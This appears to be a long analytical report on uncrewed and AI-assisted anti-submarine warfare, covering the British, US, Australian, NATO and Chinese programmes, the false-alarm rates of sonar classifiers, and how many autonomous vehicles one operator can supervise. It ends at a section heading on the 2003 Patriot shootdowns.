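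The Royal Navy has begun to organise for uncrewed vessels. In April 2026 its head, First Sea Lord General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, said he wanted uncrewed escorts sailing beside warships within two years, according to RUSI's *Advances Towards a Hybrid Royal Navy*. By December the navy had formed its first autonomous squadron, according to UA.News' *Royal Navy develops anti-submarine warfare service*.

### From trailing submarines to escorting a carrier

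Sea Hunter, the American vessel that inspired much of this, was originally meant only to hunt submarines. DARPA started the project in 2010 to develop an uncrewed vessel that could find a quiet diesel-electric submarine and follow it for months with only occasional human direction. That would have automated tracking and trailing in forward areas years before the Hudson Institute published its plan. Sea Hunter first went to sea in 2016.

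The US Navy then found other uses for Sea Hunter. In 2017 the navy ordered an improved version, Seahawk, from the American company Leidos, which delivered it in 2021. By the Rim of the Pacific exercise of 2022, Sea Hunter was carrying electronic warfare equipment and only Seahawk was towing a sonar array. USNI News' *RIMPAC 2022* (2022) describes how a detachment aboard the destroyer USS Fitzgerald controlled Seahawk and worked with the ship's tactical staff, using the vessel as an extra sensor for the destroyer. Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the navy's first USV division, thought the pairing would also make it hard for an opponent facing four ships to tell which one had a crew.

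In January 2026 Captain Garrett Miller, who commands the group responsible for these vessels, said both would stop being experimental and deploy that year. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, says they are equipped to send data to crewed ships for ASW. Miller also announced three USV divisions, each with its own commander, and said the navy had created a career path for officers who specialise in uncrewed systems. The US Navy is thus putting its own officers in charge of uncrewed vessels, whereas Britain's first large service will depend on a company's staff.

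Miller said that the number of small USVs had grown from four to hundreds during 2025, but Fletcher connects only the two medium vessels with anti-submarine work.

The uncrewed ship Seahawk sailed with the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt in the autumn. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* dates the group's departure from San Diego to 8 October, while The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) puts it in late September and gives the Middle East as the destination. Hung Cao, the acting navy secretary, praised the vessel, saying "Imagine having more guns out there". Leidos had delivered it unarmed, to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The navy did not give details of what it carried on this voyage, so it may not have been hunting submarines.

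If it was, the hunt was defensive, because Seahawk was there to help protect the carrier and its escorts. The deployment does show that an uncrewed vessel of 145 tons can join a carrier group on a real operation. Leidos's figures suggest that the design is reliable enough for long voyages. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026), Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles by itself from Hawaii to San Diego, and the company's vessels and software have logged over 200,000 nautical miles in 14,000 hours. That is an average of about 14 knots, close to the 15 knots used in the Australian fleet model.

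The navy wants many more vessels of this size. In May 2026 it chose seven companies for sea trials, and it hopes to field 36 medium USVs by the end of September 2027. If all of them towed sonar arrays 2,000 nautical miles from port, about 18 could be on patrol at any time. With a sonar range of five kilometres against a very quiet submarine, those 18 could search about 36,000 square nautical miles a day, roughly four times the area to which SOSUS could narrow a submarine's position. That would be a useful force at one or two straits. But Miller said that the navy will keep buying USVs that carry their equipment in containers and that these could deliver weapons, and a vessel carrying a container of missiles may not have a towed array.

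The Orca, an extra-large UUV that the navy ordered from Boeing to lay mines, is the closest American match for attack at choke points. It has also had the most trouble. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Orca was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64%, over its original cost estimate. The Defense Science Board had described the same pattern in earlier UUV programmes. Boeing delivered the first test vehicle in December 2023.

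### Australia, NATO, China and Russia

Australia has gone furthest in ordering large UUVs in quantity. In September 2025 its government announced an A$1.7 billion contract with the American company Anduril for dozens of Ghost Sharks, extra-large UUVs for surveillance and strike. They could operate far from home, which suits a country whose likely opponents must pass through the straits to its north. However, the government did not present them mainly as submarine hunters, and "strike" could mean attacks on ships or ports.

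The AUKUS partners' joint work has been more modest. Baird Maritime's *US, UK and Australian navies conduct unmanned systems exercise* describes six weeks of trials, some of them off south-western Australia, in which divers and survey teams used underwater vehicles to inspect seabed infrastructure and rehearse responses to a threat. The trials used small vehicles to practise protecting home waters and did not include hunting a submarine.

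NATO relies mostly on its members' forces. Their most relevant step came in November 2026, when the ten countries of the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern European states, agreed that their navies would work together more closely. According to the Ministry of Defence's *New Royal Navy-Led Northern Navies Initiative*, one nation's task group could direct allied sensors and uncrewed vessels, and future vehicles could connect to any member's command system.

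This resembles the Mosaic idea of giving command to whoever can reach the vehicles, but across borders. A Norwegian frigate might direct a British USV owned by a company in Hampshire. The ten navies have agreed to aim for this, but they will first need compatible software, shared secrets and common rules.

Much less public evidence is available about China and Russia. China displayed extra-large UUVs at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, so it has built them, but observers can't tell from a parade whether they carry sonar or weapons, or how well they work. Russia's best-known uncrewed underwater project, Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed vehicle for attacking coastal targets, so it has little to do with hunting submarines.

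Russia is also still investing in crewed submarines. On 27 November 2026 it commissioned the Perm, a nuclear-powered boat that carries Zircon hypersonic missiles, according to UA.News. Suppression would be least effective against this kind of boat.

### Is this a shift to the offensive?

Most of Britain's money for submarine hunting still goes to crewed forces, although ministers call Atlantic Bastion a transformation of the field. Over the four years to March 2030, the investment plan gives £4.1 billion to the Type 26 anti-submarine frigate, £1.6 billion to Merlin helicopters and £190 million to the older Type 23 frigates. Together these sums are nearly four times the funding for the whole Hybrid Navy, even without counting attack submarines and patrol aircraft. In February 2026 the Royal Navy (2026) announced a £40 million contract for sonobuoys for its Merlins alone, almost half the value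 of the Atlantic Net framework. *UK exposes covert Russian submarine operation in and around UK waters* mentions a further £100 million for the crewed P-8 aircraft.

Spending is only a rough guide to how far navies have moved, because a frigate costs far more than a USV. Even a small share of the British budget could change how much of the North Atlantic the navy can watch, if the sensors work about as well as the Australian model assumes.

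The expectations of the officers in charge are better evidence. Captain Chris Hill, who directs Atlantic Net, told a conference in April 2026 that the listening service was there "to augment, not replace, crewed platforms and fixed systems". He also said it would reduce risk while the navy moves away from some of its current vessels. The Type 23 frigates will retire in stages up to 2033, and the service may partly cover for them. On this reading, Britain turned to uncrewed sensors as much because it was short of frigates as because it had adopted a new theory of ASW.

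The location could also suit either offensive or defensive operations. The gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom is one of the choke points in the Hudson plan, but it is also about 2,000 kilometres from the Russian bases on the Kola Peninsula and is the last barrier before the open Atlantic. The ministry gives defensive reasons for watching it, namely protecting cables, shipping routes and Britain's own missile submarines.

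Those who see a real shift can point out that the same sensors would serve an offensive campaign. SOSUS was only a listening system, but American submarines used it to find Soviet ones. A government with a working network in the gap could order its frigates and submarines to attack everything the network detected, without new equipment. Navies also keep their most sensitive underwater work secret, so they may have tested more than the public record shows, especially with weapons.

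The programmes furthest along automate the search and leave the attack to crews. Apart from the Orca's mines, uncrewed attack is mainly at the planning stage. The table shows where programmes stood in December 2026. Where an official description does not specify the role or area, the entry gives the most likely interpretation.

| Programme | What the machines do | Where | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
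| Royal Navy gliders | Measure the water; no search | Home waters and the North Atlantic | In service since 2015 |
| Atlantic Net (UK) | Search, sort data and give warning | A choke point, mainly to protect home waters | Tested; framework agreed, service due in 2027 |
| Type 92 (UK) | Search and perhaps track, in support of frigates | North Atlantic | Planned |
| Type 93 (UK) | Search and perhaps attack, with crewed submarines | Possibly forward | Planned for 2030; similar vehicle tested |
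| Seahawk and Sea Hunter (US) | Navigate by themselves and extend crewed ships' sensors | With a carrier group or destroyers, so mainly defensive | Seahawk deployed in autumn 2026 |
| Medium USV programme (US) | Depends on the container carried | Either | Trials; 36 vessels wanted by September 2027 |
| Orca (US) | Lay mines | Forward | First test vehicle delivered in 2023, years late |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | Surveillance and strike; ASW role unclear | Probably forward | Ordered in 2025 |
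| Northern Navies Initiative (ten European states) | Share control of sensors and vehicles | Northern Europe and the North Atlantic | Agreed in November 2026 |
| Extra-large UUVs (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Displayed in 2025 |

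## How well can machines detect and identify a submarine?

Atlantic Net and similar programmes depend on software to pick out a submarine from everything else that makes a sound or returns an echo in the sea. In published tests, software sorts merchant ships into types fairly well if its training data included the same ships, and much less well if it didn't. Navies have tried such software against real submarines, but public accounts of those trials don't give the number of missed submarines or false alarms. False alarms matter because submarines are so rare that most alerts from even an accurate classifier may be false.

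### From sound to a labelled track

The first step, beamforming, uses an array of hydrophones to pick out sound from one direction at a time. If two hydrophones are 1.5 metres apart and a sound arrives at 30 degrees from the perpendicular to the line joining them, it travels 0.75 metres farther to one and arrives there half a millisecond later. Software shifts the recordings to cancel such delays, then adds them, so sound from the chosen direction builds up while noise from elsewhere partly cancels. With 100 hydrophones and unrelated noise at each, the ratio of signal power to noise power rises a hundredfold.

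In passive sonar, the software then draws a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. The steady tones of machinery appear as thin lines, called tonals. For example, a seven-bladed propeller turning twice a second can produce a line at 14 hertz. The software needs about ten seconds of sound to separate two tones a tenth of a hertz apart.

In active sonar, a matched filter compares the incoming sound with a copy of the transmitted pulse, producing a map of echoes by direction and distance. Many systems then compare each point on the map with its neighbours and set a detection threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate roughly constant as the background changes.

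Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false contacts. Suppose the map has 360 directions and 1,000 distances, and noise crosses the threshold at one point in 10,000. Each ping then gives 36 false contacts, or more than 2,000 an hour at one ping a minute. A higher threshold would remove many of them but would also miss the faintest submarines. *Sonar Point Cloud Processing to Identify Sea Turtles by Pattern Analysis* (2022) notes that researchers report high false-alarm rates in real seas. *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (2026), a study of whale detection, states that a signal's strength relative to the background determines how hard it is to detect.

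A classifier then labels each contact. Many recent classifiers are neural networks that researchers first train on photographs and then retrain on sonar data treated as images. *False Alarm Reduction for Active Sonars using Deep Learning Architectures*, by Buß, Benen and colleagues, compares several such networks with standard sonar processing.

Finally, tracking software links the contacts by predicting where a moving object should be at the next ping and looking for a contact near that point. A submarine at 10 knots moves about 300 metres in a minute, so its contacts form a plausible path, which random noise seldom produces. With several receivers, the software must also work out which contacts belong to the same object. If two receivers each report ten contacts, there are 100 possible pairs, of which at most ten can be right. A third receiver eliminates most of the false pairs.

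### Tests on merchant ships

Much of the public data on ship noise comes from hydrophones that Ocean Networks Canada operates near Vancouver. Merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, so researchers can label each recording with the ship that was passing. Submerged submarines do not broadcast their identity, so researchers cannot label recordings of them this way.

Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, found a flaw in how researchers usually test classifiers on these data. Researchers divide the recordings at random between training and testing, so the same ship often appears in both. A network can then score well by memorising individual ships instead of learning the features common to a type of ship, such as tankers or tugs. Hashemi and colleagues trained one type of network on a random split and again with each ship confined to either training or testing.

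| Data set | Task | Accuracy when training and test share ships | Accuracy on new ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | Tell four ship types apart | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | Tell four ship types and background noise apart | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip | Tell four ship types and background noise apart | 83% | 67% |

Guessing among five equally common classes would score 20%, so the networks had learned something general, though much less than the usual test suggested. Scores fell furthest on VTUAD, probably because it contains only 93 ships, five of them tankers, while this part of UniqueShip has more than 3,000. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) had already used a stricter test on DeepShip. It used recordings up to November 2017 for training and later ones for testing, and almost 60% of the later recordings came from ships that were not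 in the training data.

Hashemi and colleagues also found that doubling the number of ships recorded raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of recording raised it by about one. If the gain from adding ships continued at that rate, getting from 67% to 90% would take recordings of roughly two million ships, far more than the world's merchant fleet contains, though a better method might need fewer.

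These tests were easier than a submarine hunt in one respect, because every ship was within four kilometres of the hydrophone for VTUAD, and within two for DeepShip and UniqueShip. If sound spreads equally in all directions, it is a hundredth as strong at 20 kilometres as at two. But the networks were also limited by coarse spectrograms. The best-performing version used slices of sound about a twentieth of a second long, too short to separate tones less than about 20 hertz apart. Naval software that can separate closer tones could do better.

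Recognising an individual ship is harder than recognising its type. *ONCship* (2026) describes a classifier trained on about 4,521 hours of recordings. It named the right ship just over 53% of the time and included it in its top five guesses nearly 70% of the time. That is far better than chance, but the paper leaves improving performance with other hydrophones and in other waters to future work.

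Such a change can expose what a network has learned. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) tested whether software could match two recordings of the same vessel. It measured the chance that a true match scored higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. On ShipsEar, a collection of 90 recordings from one site in Spain, the software scored 0.857 when the researchers mixed in recordings from another collection. Most of its apparent skill came from recognising the site and the recording equipment. Without those cues, the score fell by 0.30, almost to the level of guessing.

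### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose sensors in a strait produce 1,000 contacts in a week, and two of them are submarines. A classifier flags 95% of submarines and 5% of everything else. These assumed rates are better than any of the ship-type scores above. On average, the classifier flags 1.9 submarines and 49.9 other objects, so fewer than 4% of its alerts are for submarines.

If an aircraft needed two hours to check each alert, false alerts would take about 100 flying hours a week. British aircraft flew at roughly that rate to track three Russian submarines in the spring of 2026. Crews might also stop checking alerts carefully if about 24 in 25 were false.

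Detecting more submarines would hardly help, because a classifier that flagged every one would add only 0.1 true alerts a week. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.19%, or one in 525.

A second sensor can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. The table shows the effect of requiring sensors to agree when each has the same 95% and 5% rates. In the two rows with shared mistakes, the second sensor repeats some of the first's false alarms, but the two still detect submarines independently.

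| Sensors that must agree | Submarines flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.90 | 49.9 | 4% |
| Two, with independent mistakes | 1.81 | 2.5 | 42% |
| Two, the second repeating a fifth of the first's false alarms | 1.81 | 10.0 | 15% |
| Two, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 1.81 | 25.0 | 7% |
| Three, with independent mistakes | 1.71 | 0.1 | 93% |

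Sensors often make the same mistakes. Two buoys running the same software near the same fishing boat will probably both mislabel it. Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A wreck returns an active sonar echo but makes no machinery noise, so passive sonar can help rule it out. But a very quiet submarine may also return an echo and make no detectable noise, so requiring detection by both active and passive sonar would miss some of the most dangerous submarines.

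Cueing also helps, because it raises the share of contacts that are submarines. Suppose a satellite shows that a submarine has sailed, and the search narrows to 20 contacts, one of which is the submarine. The same classifier then produces, on average, 0.95 true alerts and 0.95 false ones, so half its alerts are real. Forward hunting may therefore make classification easier if the cue is good and traffic in the strait is light.

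### The RIMPAC test

In the summer of 2026 the US Navy tested Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX system at the Rim of the Pacific exercise (RIMPAC) off Hawaii. Five submarines took part, according to *5 Naval Capability Demonstrations at RIMPAC 2026* (Collins, 2026). Two MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, and SensorMAX monitored the sound and helped the crews identify targets. Operators on the ground labelled new sounds, retrained the software and sent the update to the helicopters by encrypted radio link.

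Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that each retraining took less than five minutes and that a crew could monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. The company also claims the exercise proved that the system could detect and track threats faster and more effectively than traditional methods, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates to support this. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) takes its performance details from the company.

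The only published measure of detection comes from an earlier trial. In *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, a Lockheed Martin engineer says SensorMAX cut the time to initial detection of a standard training target by seven and a half minutes, when the company had expected five. A submarine at 10 knots covers 1.25 nautical miles in seven and a half minutes, so the saving could be useful, but outsiders can't tell how large an improvement it is without knowing how long detection usually takes. Exercises are also easier than patrols in one way, because crews know that submarines are taking part and can expect more of their alerts to be real.

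Quick retraining may be the most useful part of the system, since no classifier can learn the sound of a new submarine before someone records it. But it could also spread mistakes quickly. If an operator labels the sound of a fishing boat's pump as a submarine, every helicopter that receives the update may make the same error, so agreement between the helicopters would be weak evidence of a submarine.

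### AUKUS and NATO trials

In December 2023, the AUKUS defence ministers announced that P-8 patrol aircraft would use AI to process data from each country's sonobuoys (The Day, *U.S. Navy, U.K., Australia will test AI*). That month, the British defence laboratory Dstl (2023) said British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time.

The partners tested newer versions in the American exercise Black Widow in March 2025. An Australian P-8A first carried the software that summer, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). Captain Adam Allica, one of the Australian officers leading the work, said the models were designed to help crews locate and identify adversaries faster than people could alone, but the announcement includes no scores. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who is responsible for the safe use of AI in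 the project, described the AI as "a helper, not a decider".

Britain's P-8s have been slower to get the software. In *Boeing P-8*, a written answer to Parliament in June 2026, the defence minister Pollard (2026) said only that the RAF planned to fly with the algorithms in the future, and that Britain would learn from its partners' use of them until then.

NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE), in Italy, has tested networks of underwater robots against submarines since 2011. Marine Technology News' *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2017) reports that the centre would not discuss its findings in detail but named the required detection and false-alarm rates as an unsolved problem. *COLD23 Post-Cruise Report* (Been and Tesei, 2023) describes a trial with a cluster of sonar nodes on the seabed in shallow water. A 2025 trial, COLD25, included an Italian Navy submarine. CMRE's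 *Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2026) quotes an Italian admiral praising the 2025 trial but gives no performance figures.

Other NATO work has tested whether the machines can cooperate. UDT's *Concept demonstration of a NATO ASW barrier with Maritime Unmanned Systems* (2025) describes an autonomous multistatic barrier in which systems from several countries shared tasks and pursued contacts automatically. JASCO's *Underwater glider swarm demonstrates persistent maritime surveillance and ASW barrier operations* reports that, in a separate exercise that year, eleven gliders with passive sensors located an underwater target in near real time. JASCO makes acoustic equipment and took part in the trial. The target was a Gavia, a small UUV, so the result is weak evidence about finding a submarine whose crew is trying to hide.

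### Chinese claims

In August 2025, a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a study in the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the team's AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%.

Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* says that the 5% figure came from simulations, so it depends on how quiet the team made its simulated submarines, how those submarines tried to escape, and how many sensors the hunters had. Press accounts differ on what the figure means. Army Recognition describes it as the chance of escaping both detection and neutralisation, while the German broadcaster DW says the system detects 95% of submarines. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, so nobody could use the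 figure to estimate how many alerts would be real.

DW suggests that the claim may be psychological warfare, advertising a weapon to persuade opponents that resistance is useless. That is possible, but the method is plausible. The system combines sound from buoys and hydrophones with measurements of temperature and salinity, the same kinds of data that Western navies use. The study is better evidence of what Chinese engineers are trying to build than of how well the system would work at sea.

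### Too few submarines to learn from

Navies hold secret recordings of submarines, and their classifiers may be better than any described publicly. But they have few submarines to record. The Hudson Institute counted about 125 Chinese and Russian submarines in 2020, while the full UniqueShip collection covers 4,218 vessels. A submarine's sound also varies with its speed, depth and state of repair, and with whether it is running on battery or snorkelling.

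Allies cannot easily pool their recordings either. The Australian Naval Institute notes that sonobuoy data can reveal what a country can detect, where its buoys are and which submarines it is tracking. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea* adds that sharing data may give away a sensor's range and sensitivity, or its library of known sounds. AUKUS may help its three members with this problem, but it doesn't help other allies that watch the same seas.

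Researchers often use simulated data. Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection*, relied partly on simulation because real data were scarce. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) combined sound analysis with a language model that describes the detections, but tested this passive system only on simulated targets. Kuijf et al., in *Evaluation of a machine learning approach for underwater target classification*, tested how classifiers would perform in unfamiliar waters, using simulated steel spheres as targets and rock spheres as clutter (unwanted echoes). A sphere returns the same echo from every direction, whereas a submarine usually returns a much stronger echo from its side than from its bow.

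*Unsupervised active sonar contact classification through anomaly detection* (2023) describes CMRE software meant to work around the shortage by learning what the local clutter looks like and flagging anything different. The software describes each echo by 32 numbers, such as how the energy spreads over time and frequency, and groups similar echoes into clusters. In case a submarine was present during training, it discards very small clusters and the 20% of points farthest from the centre of each remaining cluster. It then scores each new contact from 0 to 1 for similarity to the clutter and treats a low score as an anomaly.

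The researchers tested this at sea with an echo repeater, a towed device that sends back an artificial echo. They concluded that the software could handle varied clutter without labelled examples. This would suit an uncrewed vehicle that cannot manoeuvre well enough to track every contact for long. But the software first needs a survey of the area, and surveying near an opponent's port would be dangerous. An unusual echo may also come from a whale or a new wreck, so the method finds possible submarines without confirming that they are submarines.

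### Decoys and identity

The base-rate example covers only accidental errors, but decoys are designed to cause errors. It is easier for a decoy to copy a submarine's tones than to copy the echo of a 100-metre hull from several directions at once, so multistatic sonar should help, as long as the receivers are well placed.

Chinese researchers also claim progress against decoys. The Defense Post's *China's AI Torpedo Tech Claims to See Through Submarine Decoys* reports a study from China's navy and its state shipbuilder, in which torpedo software distinguished submarines from decoys with an average accuracy of 92.2%. If that rate applied equally to submarines and decoys, and a submarine released five decoys, about 30% of the objects the software labeled as submarines would be decoys. The share could be much higher if the software had not been trained on that type of decoy.

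Software that correctly labels a contact as a submarine may still not identify whose it is. Russia, China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam all operate Russian-built Kilo-class submarines, so recognising the class does not establish the nationality. The software would have to recognise the individual boat, and *ONCship*'s classifier did that only about half the time with merchant ships. A classifier that chooses from a list of known boats will also misidentify any boat not on the list as one of them, unless its designers include an "unknown" option.

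Navies can avoid part of this problem by following a submarine from its home port, because a continuous track preserves its identity. But uncrewed vehicles would have to hand the submarine over to one another many times. If each handover had a 95% chance of keeping the right submarine, the vehicles would have about a 60% chance of still following it after ten handovers. Before ordering an attack, a commander would need to know how often the vehicles had lost and regained the contact, as well as the classifier's confidence score for its latest label.

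## How many machines can one person supervise well?

Somebody has to notice when a vehicle loses the submarine it is tracking or starts following a fishing boat. The Hudson Institute's plan saves labour only if a few people can do this for many vehicles. Estimates from tests with other robots range from fewer than two per person to about a dozen, and the number would probably be towards the lower end during an attack. *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025) notes that research on how people work with USVs is scarce compared with research on UAVs and self-driving cars.

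Engineers call this work supervisory control. The operator sets goals, monitors the vehicles through a computer and steps in when something goes wrong, but does not steer them. The operator is on the loop, in the terms used earlier.

### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is an estimate of how many similar vehicles one operator can run at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a study of military robot swarms, credits the idea to Olsen and Goodrich, who published it in 2003:

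fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with a vehicle. While one vehicle works alone, the operator can attend to NT/IT others, so the total is NT/IT + 1.

Suppose an uncrewed surface vessel towing an array can search for 30 minutes before an operator has to check its contacts and course, and the check takes five minutes. The fan-out, or the number of vessels one operator can supervise, is 30/5 + 1, or seven. When the same vessel closes on a submarine to attack, it might run alone for only two minutes before needing four minutes of attention. The fan-out then falls to 1.5, so three vessels need two operators.

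Those times are assumed, but measured values vary just as widely. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66, or 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier tests in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. In trials for *FleetScape* (2026), each inspection drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, for five to 51 seconds at a time, which implies a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve.

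One person can supervise many more machines when each order goes to a whole group. According to *GURU* (2026), one person supervised 100 robots of different types in DARPA field studies, but the workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Group orders would suit a search, in which twenty vehicles can share one plan. They would help less with contacts, because someone has to examine the evidence for each one.

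Fan-out also measures only how many vehicles an operator can keep working. A vehicle that has misclassified a whale as a submarine does not alert the operator, so its neglect time may look long because nobody has checked it.

### When several vehicles call at once

The formula assumes that vehicles need attention one at a time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot training, estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 31% of a shared operator's time, depending on the task. It warns that such averages don't establish a maximum for simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

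In a standard queueing model, suppose the time each vehicle runs alone still averages 30 minutes and the attention it then needs still averages five, but both times vary at random. With seven vehicles, a vehicle waits about eight minutes on average for attention, even though the operator is idle for nearly a fifth of the time. With four vehicles, the average wait is less than three minutes.

An eight-minute wait is usually tolerable in a search, since a submarine at 10 knots moves only 1.3 nautical miles in that time. Delays matter more in an attack. With two vehicles and the shorter times, the average wait is 2 minutes 40 seconds. A submarine at 20 knots covers almost a nautical mile in that time, so a small weapon aimed at its old position might miss.

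A navy therefore has to staff for the attack phase. At a fan-out of seven, three operators could supervise 21 vehicles during a search. If six of those vehicles joined an attack, they would need four operators and the other fifteen would still need three, for a total of seven.

The navy could keep the extra four people in reserve and call them in when a contact looked promising. That would cost less than keeping all seven on watch, but the newcomers would need time to understand the situation. The reserve might also be too small when it was most needed, because the Hudson plan is meant for an opponent who sends out many submarines at once.

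Sudden changes in the number of vehicles also make supervision harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms and had to name the colour of the one drone that vanished in each clip. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. After small reductions, people still reported about as much effort as before, or more than usual for a swarm of the new size.

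Watching coloured dots is much simpler than hunting submarines, and Hunt and colleagues accept that software could do most such monitoring. But the *Mosaic Warfare* rule for reassigning vehicles after jamming would produce jumps like these. An officer on a frigate might suddenly take over five vehicles, each with an unfamiliar set of contacts.

### A staffing model for submarines

The submarine officers Landreth and Pfau, writing for CIMSEC, modelled staffing for SSN(X), the US Navy's planned next attack submarine. SSN(X) would launch and recover its own UUVs, but operators would be scarce because every extra person aboard needs food, a bunk and oxygen. An earlier version of the model gave each UUV its own crew, as the US military does with large armed UAVs, so crew numbers limited how many UUVs could work at once.

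In the revised model, the number of UUVs per operator depends on the task. One operator handles one UUV when it uses weapons, up to three when they search or track under supervision, and up to 18 when they work by themselves on unarmed tasks such as seabed surveys. Landreth and Pfau call the limit of three a first approximation. The table shows how far the UUVs scan in a day with four crews.

| UUVs aboard | Miles scanned with one UUV per crew | Miles scanned with up to three UUVs per crew |
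|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 247 |
| 4 | 240 | 330 |
| 6 | 240 | 494 |
| 8 | 240 | 659 |

If each crew can supervise only one UUV, extra vehicles don't increase the distance scanned, because only two of the four crews are on duty at a time. If each crew can supervise three, eight UUVs can each work 69% of the time and together scan 2.75 times as far. Raising the limit to 18 doesn't increase the distance further, but it reduces the number of crews needed from four to two.

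This result depends almost entirely on the assumed ratios. The model also measures miles scanned rather than mistakes noticed, so an operator who overlooked every false contact would score as well as a careful one.

The attack phase is the bottleneck here too, because the ratio for weapons allows each crew to control only one UUV. About five or six of the eight UUVs would be at work at any time during a search. If they found a submarine, the two crews on duty could control two UUVs in the attack, leaving three or four unsupervised. Waking the other two crews would still leave one or two unsupervised, and all four crews would be tired the next day.

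### How often people catch the software's mistakes

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant naval experiment. In it, 36 trained service members who do this kind of work searched sonar images for threatening objects on the seabed. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and completed four sessions. In three of the sessions, imperfect software circled possible targets.

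The software's cues barely helped rested participants, who found 79.4% of the main targets with them and 78.7% without. They accepted between 21% and 27% of the false cues and rejected between 17% and 22% of the correct ones.

After a night without sleep, the participants still found about 78% of the targets, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The score for how well confidence separated right from wrong answers fell from 0.75 to 0.70, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The drop is modest, but a commander ashore may have to rely mostly on how sure the operator sounds. The participants always had the software's cues when they were tired, so the experiment did not test whether the software protected them from the effects of fatigue.

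Staying vigilant would probably be harder on a long submarine watch. Each set of images contained ten targets, while a sonar operator may go weeks without encountering a submarine. If most alerts are also false, as the base-rate arithmetic suggests, the operator may get used to dismissing them.

Automation can also slow people down when it fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. Software moved aircraft out of each other's way for half the students and only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths for the rest. In both groups, the software missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more capable software took 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve the conflicts it missed, though they resolved about as many. Psychologists call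 this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Twelve seconds would hardly matter in most submarine searches, but the effect of workload is more worrying. When students rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the software had missed. An operator would therefore be most likely to overlook an error when several vehicles needed attention.

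Software recommendations can help people choose better but also make them less careful. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions by comparing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The software recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time. The students chose correctly 85% of the time by themselves and 89% with a recommendation, which was better than either the students or the software alone.

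With a recommendation, though, the students were slightly worse at noticing wrong information on the display, at 93% compared with 94%. This is a mild form of automation bias. Submarine hunters have less chance to correct it because they seldom find out whether they were right, whereas the students found out after every mission.

Explanations are a common remedy. In the same experiment, showing the students how the software had weighed each factor improved their choices only when they also had a recommendation to check. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of earlier experiments, describes cases in which explanations helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites other studies in which explanations brought no benefit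 or made people more inclined to agree with the machine.

The type of explanation also matters. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports the finding in its title, again from a task with uncrewed vehicles. This is inconvenient for sonar, because a confidence score is the easiest thing for a classifier to display. An operator could probably make better use of the tones or echoes that led to the label, and a list of their other possible sources.

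Better alerts may help operators notice problems. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that people watching autonomous ground and air vehicles reported better awareness when they received touch signals, with no increase in workload.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

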